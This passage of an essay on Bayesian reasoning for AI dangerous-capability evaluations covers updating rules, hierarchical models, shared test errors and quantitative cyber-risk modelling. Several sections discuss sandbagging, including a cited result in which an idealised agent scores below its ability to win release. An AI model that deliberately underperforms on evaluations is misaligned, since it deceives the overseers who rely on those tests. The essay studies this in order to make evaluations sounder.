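Including V also limits what repeated tests can establish. Suppose the model fails a second, similar test, and that it either tried on both or on neither. The probability of C falls only from 0.115 to 0.068, and further failures of this kind can never bring it below 0.0625. Each failure makes it less likely that the model has C and tried, but does nothing to rule out a model that has C and never tries. An assessor who multiplied by 0.19 for each failure would reach 0.025 after two tests and 0.005 after three. To justify a probability below 0.0625, the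 assessor needs evidence that the model was trying.

### Must the assessor know where the verdict came from?

*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber, 2014) defends Jeffrey's rule with an example in which an experience changes someone's beliefs about only one partition. Sophia looks at a sock, and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing else in her beliefs changes, she does not come to believe that she saw the sock. As far as she can tell, somebody could have told her the colour, or her confidence could have risen through a lapse of rationality. Learning that the lighting makes every sock look red then gives her no reason to lower her probability that this one is red. If she does know that she relied on her eyes, either the partition must include the lighting or her beliefs must already relate the lighting to the sock's colour.

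Huber concludes that Weisberg's paradox may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but does not show that the rule is invalid. This seems right, though the limit is serious for readers of evaluations.

An assessor who receives the figure 0.115 with no explanation is in Sophia's position. If they later hear that the model didn't try on one test, they can't tell whether the figure rested on that test, on several others or on none. An assessor who knows that the figure came from the test should link C to V as soon as they read it. Before anyone discovers a fault, assessors need to know how heavily the verdict relied on each test.

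### Evidence that depends on a background theory

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts Weisberg's criticism and proposes a different rule. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She had thought red and green equally likely. She is 90 percent sure that the lighting is normal, and otherwise it comes from a trick light that can give the cube any apparent colour. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is not, she has no evidence about the colour. With T₁, T₂, … for the background theories, which form a partition, and Eᵢ for what the evidence would be if Tᵢ were true, Gallow's rule is:

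q(H) = Σᵢ p(H | Tᵢ and Eᵢ) p(Tᵢ)

The probability that the cube is red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If Sabeen then discovers the trick light, the probability goes back to 0.5.

If Sabeen instead took herself to have learned "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" and conditioned on that, her probability of normal lighting would fall from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82. The corresponding statement about green would lower it by the same amount, so she could predict the drop before looking. Gallow points out that a bookmaker could sell her a bet on normal lighting for $99, wait until she has looked, and buy it back for $90 whatever colour she saw.

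The simple version of Gallow's rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories. This suits the trick light, which is equally likely to make the cube look red or green, but not the failed test, because a model that isn't trying is much more likely to fail than one that is. If we treat the failure as evidence only when the model tried, the rule leaves V at 0.9 and puts C at about 0.10. Gallow therefore adds a correction that lets each theory gain or lose probability according to how well it predicted the evidence common to all the theories. Here the failure can count as evidence under both theories, and the corrected rule then gives the Bayesian figures, 0.852 for V and 0.115 for C.

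When Gallow's rule is applied to one piece of evidence at a time, the answer can still depend on the order. He avoids this by returning to the initial probabilities each time new evidence arrives and applying all the evidence collected so far in one step. Assessors can do the same with any rule if they keep the original table and a list of the results, and recalculate when one of those results turns out to be faulty.

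Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* show that Gallow's rule, with or without the correction, is a special case of Jeffrey conditioning on the conjunctions of each theory with its evidence. Gallow's rule is perhaps most useful for choosing the new probabilities of those conjunctions when nobody has estimated how often a model would fail.

### Seeing how a statement is true

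*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) raises a more recent objection to rigidity. When people learn that a statement is true, they often pick up hints about how it is true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign tells us only that, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If we instead see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is or seeing the other, the probability is 1/2. Conditioning on "at least one landed heads" gives 1/3 in both cases, because it leaves the relative probabilities of the ways the statement could be true unchanged.

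Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, averages over what the observation might have shown. If O is the observation and e₁, e₂, … are the different facts it might have presented to us, then:

q(H) = Σᵢ q(O presents eᵢ) p(H | O presents eᵢ)

This rule applies naturally to a failed test. Suppose a model fails a simpler test exactly when it lacks C or did not try. Conditioning on the failure alone gives C a probability of 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06. Now suppose evaluators read the transcript and think lack of skill and lack of effort are equally likely explanations. In the first case, the model lacks C. In the second, if the signs of low effort are not evidence about C, its probability is still 0.4. The average of 0 and 0.4 is 0.20, more than three times the probability from the failure alone.

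A Bayesian could reply that the evaluators should condition on everything in the transcript. Yablo accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could specify the relevant details and work out their implications in advance. That doubt seems justified for a long transcript.

Active conditioning is not rigid with respect to "the model failed", so the transcript can change how likely it is that the model failed from lack of skill rather than lack of effort. But it has the same form as Jeffrey conditioning, with a partition of the facts that the observation might have presented, so evaluators still have to list the possibilities. If nobody considers that the grading script might be broken, a transcript of the model's answers will not add that possibility to the calculation.

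### When effort depends on capability

The example assumed that C and V were independent, which is doubtful for sandbagging because a model without a dangerous capability has little to hide. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, analyse an idealised agent that faces a series of tests and loses its chance of release if its total score for dangerous abilities reaches a limit. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's best policy is to score below its ability. The result is about a mathematical agent that understands the tests and wants to be released. It does not show that current models reason in this way, but it gives a reason to expect effort and capability to be linked in a model that does.

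Suppose that a model with C tries with probability 0.78 and a model without it tries with probability 0.98. The overall probability of V is still 0.9, but the results are quite different:

| | C and V independent | Capable models less likely to try |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After a failure | 0.115 | 0.168 |
| After learning that V is false | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The failure is now less reassuring from the start. Because most models that don't try have C, discovering that the model did not try is strong evidence that it has C. An assessor who just crossed out the failure and returned to 0.4 would badly underestimate the risk.

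Evaluators should therefore avoid using a single V for every way a test can go wrong. Whether a scaffold breaks for technical reasons probably depends little on whether the model has C, so discovering such a fault should return the probability to about 0.4. Discovering deliberate underperformance should raise it above 0.4. If evaluators know only that the score was too low, and not why, the probability should lie between these two values, depending on how likely they think each cause is.

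### Faults that nobody thought of

A model of the evidence can include sandbagging, leaked items and a broken grader, and still omit the fault that occurs. Gallow does not try to prove holism, but notes that a holist will expect later findings to undercut even a cautious starting statement. Sabeen could retreat from "the cube is red" to "the cube appears red", but she might then learn that a drug had made her a poor judge of appearances. An evaluator could likewise retreat from "the model can't do this" to "the model scored zero", and then find that the software had saved the wrong file.

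One precaution is to allow for an unnamed fault in the test. Suppose the assessor in the original example adds a 5 percent chance of a fault that makes any model fail with probability 0.95. The failure then lowers the probability of C to about 0.135 instead of 0.115. When someone discovers a specific fault, such as the broken grading script, the assessor can treat it as an instance of the unnamed one. This works for any fault that affects models with and without C equally, because the result then has a Bayes factor of 1. It doesn't work for a leak that helps some models more than others, or for a grader that marks one answer in five wrongly. In those cases it is better to rewrite or regrade the test and use the new result.

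If the model has no variable for the fault, the assessor has to go back to the original table, add one and reapply the evidence. Diaconis and Zabell considered this retrospective conditioning difficult because the assessor must judge how likely the fault seemed before knowing about it. It is impossible if the evaluators kept only their final probabilities.

Choosing which results to check after seeing them can also bias the risk estimate. A developer who looks for leaked answers whenever a model passes a dangerous-capability test, but seldom looks for weak elicitation when it fails, will discredit alarming results more often than reassuring ones. The final estimate would then be too low even if every correction were right. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding which checks to run before they see the results, and by running them on both passes and failures.

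## Building one statistical model from the raw results

Evaluators who keep the raw result of every test can recalculate their estimate when a test turns out to be faulty. They can also fit a single statistical model to all the results instead of updating on one verdict after another. This takes more work than setting a probability, because someone has to describe how each result was produced, but the order in which the results arrive then doesn't affect the estimate.

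### Two batches of attempts

Suppose an AI model attempts a task ten times in March and passes three times. In June it makes another ten attempts and passes eight. An assessor wants to estimate its pass rate and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Beta distributions are convenient for describing uncertainty about a rate. The uniform starting point is Beta(1, 1). Each pass adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

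| | Reading March first | Reading June first |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 |
| After one batch | Beta(4, 8), mean 0.33 | Beta(9, 3), mean 0.75 |
| After both | Beta(12, 10), mean 0.55 | Beta(12, 10), mean 0.55 |

Someone who kept only the mean of the latest batch would end at 0.75 or 0.33, depending on which batch they read last.

The answer of 0.55 can still be wrong, even though it doesn't depend on order. Suppose the evaluators gave the model better tools in June. Beta(12, 10) then describes a mix of the two set-ups, which no user would have in practice. If the assessor wants to know what a determined user could achieve, the June batch alone gives a mean of 0.75. The March batch adds very little, since the mean stays at about 0.75 even if we assume that better tools can't lower the pass rate. Pooling the batches matters more near a threshold.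 The probability that the pass rate exceeds one half is 67 percent with pooling and 97 percent with the June batch alone.

The results are some evidence of this. They are about five times as probable if the two batches have separate pass rates, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, than if the batches share a single rate. But five to one is not decisive, so the assessor also needs to know how the evaluators ran each batch.

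### Pooling related results

Keeping the batches completely separate also loses information, because results from one test usually help to predict results from similar tests. A hierarchical model is a compromise between separating the batches and pooling them. It gives each batch, task or subject its own pass rate, but assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, and it estimates the rates and the distribution together.

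The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a framework for fitting such models to evaluation results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in a paper of the same name, point out that evaluation data come in levels. An AI model makes repeated attempts at an item or task, the task belongs to a subdomain such as data science, and the subdomain belongs to a domain such as coding. In simplified form, a hierarchical model of these data is

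ln[p/(1 − p)] = m + d + t,

where p is the chance of passing, m is the AI model's general level, d is an adjustment for the domain and t is an adjustment for the task. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. At each level, the adjustments come from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread the software estimates from the results.

This effect is called partial pooling. Suppose pass rates on similar tasks follow Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.30. If the AI model passes four of five attempts at a new task, the estimate is 7/15, or about 0.47. If it passes 40 of 50, the estimate is 43/60, or about 0.72. The raw score is 0.80 in both cases, but five attempts are weak evidence that this task differs so much from the others.

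Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to the answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had given to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated pass rate was 0.47 for coding, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 0.49, and 0.84 for reasoning, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.85. Pooling all the questions would give an overall pass rate of about 0.78, because most of them tested reasoning. The overall estimate from HiBayES lies midway between the pass rates for the two domains, and its interval includes both. That width seems right, because results in two domains are little evidence of how the model would do in a third.

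On the log-odds scale, the researchers' prior for the spread between domains favoured values around 0.1, but the two domains turned out to differ by about 1.8. The analysis included thousands of questions, which was enough data to override the prior. With only a dozen questions in each domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together.

I would be more cautious than Luettgau and colleagues about one of their rules for comparing AI models.

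One approach is to treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model that has answered only five questions has an interval wide enough to contain those of many better and worse models, so this rule counts them as equivalent to it when there is too little data to tell them apart.

A hierarchical model can also include the conditions of a test. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. They added a term for reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses on a problem before answering. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A similar term could represent the better tools in the March and June example. To estimate it, the evaluators would need to run the same version of the AI model with both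 sets of tools, so that they could separate the effect of the tools from that of any change to the model between March and June.

### Tests that share an error

On most GAIA tasks, an AI model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Ten attempts at one task are therefore much weaker evidence about the model's general ability than single attempts at ten different tasks. If m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, then n attempts carry about as much information about the average pass rate as

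n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten attempts at each of 165 tasks and an invented correlation of 0.8, the 1,650 attempts are worth about 200. Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model which allowed for this clustering fitted the results better than one which did not.

Errors can also affect several tests at once. Return to K, the statement that a model has expert troubleshooting knowledge, and suppose that several teams test it. Each test has the likelihoods used earlier, so a pass has probability 0.90 with K and 0.15 without it. But all the teams took their questions from the same published collection. There is a 10 percent chance that this collection was in the training data, and if it was, the model passes every test whether or not it has K. Starting from 0.4, the probability of K is then:

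| Passes so far | If the tests' errors are independent | With the possible shared leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

A second pass makes luck a poor explanation, but the probability of a leak rises from 10 to 26 percent. The third pass slightly lowers the probability of K. A model that has K but hasn't seen the questions still fails one test in nine, so an unbroken run of passes begins to favour a leak.

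The leak is a shared error term, which is a quantity that enters the model once but affects many results. The same idea applies to numerical scores. Suppose each score is the sum of the AI model's ability, an error u common to all the tests and an error e specific to one test. The variance of the average of n scores around the true ability is

σᵤ² + σₑ²/n.

If the shared error u has a standard deviation of 5 points and each test's separate error e has one of 10, the average of 100 tests has a standard deviation of about 5.1 points. An assessor who assumed that all the errors were independent would calculate 1.1. More tests of the same kind cannot bring the true figure below 5, so it is better to add a test with different questions and a different grader.

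Researchers in this field often assume independence. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked new AI models against six OpenAI models whose success rates on each question they had already measured. They multiplied the likelihoods across questions, treating the questions as independent given a model's overall capability. With 20 questions, the method gave at least 65 percent probability to one position in the ranking. With ten or fewer, no position for DeepSeek-R1 reached 50 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 differed mainly on questions that required knowledge of the sciences, humanities or arts. This suggests that errors cluster by subject, in which case the method's confidence is probably too high.

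### Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

Testing AI agents is expensive. According to the UK AI Security Institute, solving a single task can often cost hundreds of dollars. Evaluators can save money by using the results so far to decide which tests to run next.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, and an expanded 2026 version tests it on four benchmarks. Each prompt has its own pass rate, described by a Beta distribution. The evaluators choose a summary, such as the number of prompts with a pass rate above some threshold. They next run the prompt they expect to reduce the variance of that summary most.

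For example, with a threshold of one half and uniform priors, a prompt that passes five of five runs has a 98 percent probability of having a pass rate above the threshold, and one that passes three of five has a 66 percent probability. One more run would reduce the variance by an average of 0.0004 for the first prompt and 0.018 for the second, so the next run goes to the second prompt.

On the two benchmarks for agents, this method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than testing every prompt equally often. On MT-Bench, which compares two chatbots' answers, it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it brought no clear benefit for estimating how many requests the model refuses more than 95 percent of the time. The model refused most of the requests so consistently that all the methods distributed their runs in much the same way. With thresholds of 80 percent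 or lower, the method needed 54 to 84 percent fewer runs on JailbreakBench too.

Choosing tests in this way does not bias the Beta distributions, because the chance of passing a prompt depends on its pass rate and not on why the evaluators chose it. But the runs concentrate on borderline prompts, so the share of all runs that passed no longer estimates the benchmark average. The order of testing affects which results the evaluators obtain, but not what an assessor should conclude from them.

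Early stopping works in a similar way. Suppose a model with pass probability p passes seven of ten attempts. If the evaluators had planned ten attempts, the probability of this result is 120p⁷(1 − p)³. If they had planned to stop at the seventh pass, it is 84p⁷(1 − p)³. The constants 120 and 84 cancel when the assessor applies Bayes' theorem, so a uniform prior gives a Beta(8, 4) posterior in both cases. By contrast, standard confidence intervals are calculated as if the evaluators had fixed the number of attempts in advance.

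A developer might try to exploit this by testing until the results look reassuring. Suppose a model has K, and its developer keeps testing until the evidence favours "lacks K" by 20 to 1. If the likelihoods are right, the developer will reach that ratio at most one time in 20, because the Bayes factor for a false hypothesis averages no more than 1 under any stopping rule. If it reached 20 more often than that, its average would exceed 1.

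This protection disappears if the developer leaves out some of the runs or uses the wrong likelihoods. With the likelihoods for the troubleshooting test, each failure favours "lacks K" by 8.5 to 1, so two failures take the odds past 20 to 1. But a broken scaffold would make any AI model fail twice. Stopping early is safe only if the statistical model allows for errors that affect every run.

### From capability to expected harm

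A pass rate is not yet a risk, but the research organisation SaferAI has developed a way to connect the two. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must succeed and the damage from a success.
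3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of expected harm.

The last step uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the quantities in the scenario. Where every step of an attack is necessary, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities of success, each conditional on success in the step before.

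For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss their reasons and revise their figures. A computer draws one value from each of the resulting distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times.

All the values in a draw come from the same expert, which preserves any error that the expert's estimates share. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.9, and another gives each step 0.5. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 0.729 and 0.125, which average 0.43. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.7³, or about 0.34, and would lose the pattern that an expert who gives one step a high probability tends to give the others high probabilities too.

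### A ransomware attack on a small firm

In a companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios. In one, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Without AI, the report assumes 10 such groups, each making 200 attacks a year with a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery and not for the ransom. The expected harm is therefore

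10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The report then estimates these quantities for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025, and for attackers whose AI can solve every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). The table shows some of the estimates, which came from an AI model playing five cybersecurity experts. Each cell gives the most likely value and, in brackets, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

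| | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.66 (0.18–0.93) | 0.77 (0.25–0.92) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 0.61 (0.10–0.92) | 0.60 (0.23–0.90) |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 0.76 (0.18–0.95) | 0.82 (0.26–0.95) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

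Multiplying the most likely values for all nine uncertain steps gives a success rate of about 0.11 with the AI of late 2025 and 0.14 with the stronger AI. These figures are rough, and Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values this way. A step's most likely value can differ from its average. For example, the most likely chance of running malicious code is 0.61, but the range extends much further below that than above it, so the average is probably lower.

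Nine human experts also estimated this scenario. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound, so the increase in total risk that the humans expected was sometimes more than ten times the AI's figure. The other eight scenarios have only AI estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems wise.

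The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the AI. If safeguards keep some attackers out, the added harm is smaller, and the researchers suggest including the chance of getting round the safeguards as another factor. The estimates don't include improvements in defence or the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more groups.

SaferAI estimates the harm in a scenario and leaves others to set the acceptable limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose Bayesian networks, but to work out what evidence would show that an AI model was approaching the point at which its cyber risk becomes intolerable. They illustrate the approach with phishing, breaking a general concern about AI-written scams into measurable variables. They do not propose a definitive threshold.

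They propose giving more weight to evidence other than benchmarks. They describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. A benchmark score could have shown that the agent could carry out some of the steps. The incident is more direct evidence about how many people can now mount such attacks and how many victims each can reach. SaferAI's human experts disagreed most about these two quantities.

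### Entering a verdict into a network

A network that contains only raw results gives the same answer whatever order an analyst enters them in. Order can matter again if the analyst sets one of the network's variables to somebody's final probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a network assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to the statement that an AI model can carry out the hardest steps of an attack. The expected harm is $300 million a year if the statement is true and $100 million if it is false. An institute reports a test result that is three times as probable if the statement is true as if it is false. The developer, which started from the same prior and ran a separate test, reports a final probability of 0.8.

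| How the analyst enters the developer's report | Institute's result first | Developer's report first |
|---|---|---|
| As a final probability of 0.8 | 0.80, or $260 million | 0.92, or $285 million |
| As a likelihood ratio of 6:1 | 0.92, or $285 million | 0.92, or $285 million |

Setting the probability to 0.8 after entering the institute's result erases that result. But the software would show no error, and the network would still look like a single coherent model.

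Entering 0.8 as the variable's starting probability would give 0.92 in either order, but would count the institute's test twice if the developer had already used it. SaferAI's calculations avoid the ordering problem because the analyst sets the benchmark scores at the start of the network, either as known values or as a distribution, and every other value is calculated from them. The problem would return if someone later replaced the probability of an attack step with a panel's verdict, then did the same for a variable linked to it.

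### A risk profile or a single number

A joint model produces a whole risk profile, while a decision often depends on one number. Regulators in other industries use single limits, which are easy to state and enforce. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

However, very different risks can have the same expected value. An AI model that adds $100 million of damage every year has the same expected annual harm as one with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion. A government might insure against the first and forbid the second. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distribution was so skewed that its average was above the middle half of the values. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a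 certain amount.

Averages can also hide differences in capability. Kher and colleagues compared two chatbots on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench. Each won about half the time overall, but one had more than a 75 percent chance of winning on 23 of the prompts, and the other had the same advantage on about 20 others. On JailbreakBench, they found a 90 percent probability that the model refuses at least one of the harmful requests less than 2 percent of the time. A high average refusal rate would not show this.

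A low count of prompts above a pass-rate threshold may mean that the evaluators ran too few tests. If a model passes a prompt 15 times out of 15 and the assessor starts from a uniform prior, the probability that the model's true pass rate on that prompt is above 0.9 is still only 81 percent.

A list of separate probabilities is also an incomplete profile. With each report recorded as a Bayes factor, the running example ended with K at 0.76 and A at 0.53. Those two figures are consistent with any probability from 0.28 to 0.53 for D, the danger that requires both. The joint table puts it at 0.50. Developers who publish a probability for each capability should therefore also publish the probabilities of the combinations that matter.

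It makes sense to keep the profile and calculate a single number from it for each decision. Expected harm may suit a choice between two defences, while the chance of an extreme loss matters more for deciding whether to release the model's weights. If an organisation keeps only one of these numbers, it can't calculate the other from it. Adding up SaferAI's nine scenarios wouldn't give the total cyber risk from AI, because they cover only some of the ways attackers might use it.

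### When a joint model costs too much

Researchers have not settled how to build these models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop held with 22 experts to identify the obstacles. Risk models for nuclear power and aerospace work well because engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI has too many uses for such a list. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but there is no consensus on what that is. Other open questions include how detailed a model should be, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to check the estimates and who should maintain the model as AI changes.

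Checking a model is especially difficult because attackers rarely publish their failures. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded damage doesn't change, something in the model is wrong. But this test works only after the AI is in use, and better defences could also explain the result.

The amount of work required from experts is a more immediate obstacle. The ransomware scenario has ten quantities and five levels of difficulty for each benchmark, so every expert makes 50 estimates, twice. This can take up to a month part-time for a single scenario. Making each quantity depend on both benchmarks would raise the number of estimates to 250, because there are 25 combinations of levels. The number of estimates grows just as quickly inside a network, where a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities unless the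 analyst simplifies the relationship.

A joint model is hard to justify when a simpler calculation would lead to the same decision. If the decisions would differ, an assessor can still build a small model of only the part that matters most. When several reports rely on the same questions, a shared error term for those questions may improve the estimate more than a detailed network of attackers and victims.

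Missing priors are a separate difficulty that more data can solve only in some cases. With 11 passes in 20 attempts, an assessor who starts from Beta(1, 9) estimates a pass rate of 0.40, and one who starts from Beta(9, 1) estimates 0.67. With 110 passes in 200, they estimate 0.53 and 0.57. But in the leaked-questions example, lowering the prior probability of a leak from 10 to 2 percent raises the probability of K after two passes from 0.84 to 0.94. Those passes are almost equally likely under either prior, so evaluators can't use them to tell which prior is better. If the decision depends on that difference, the evaluators should write new questions before spending a month on a larger statistical model.
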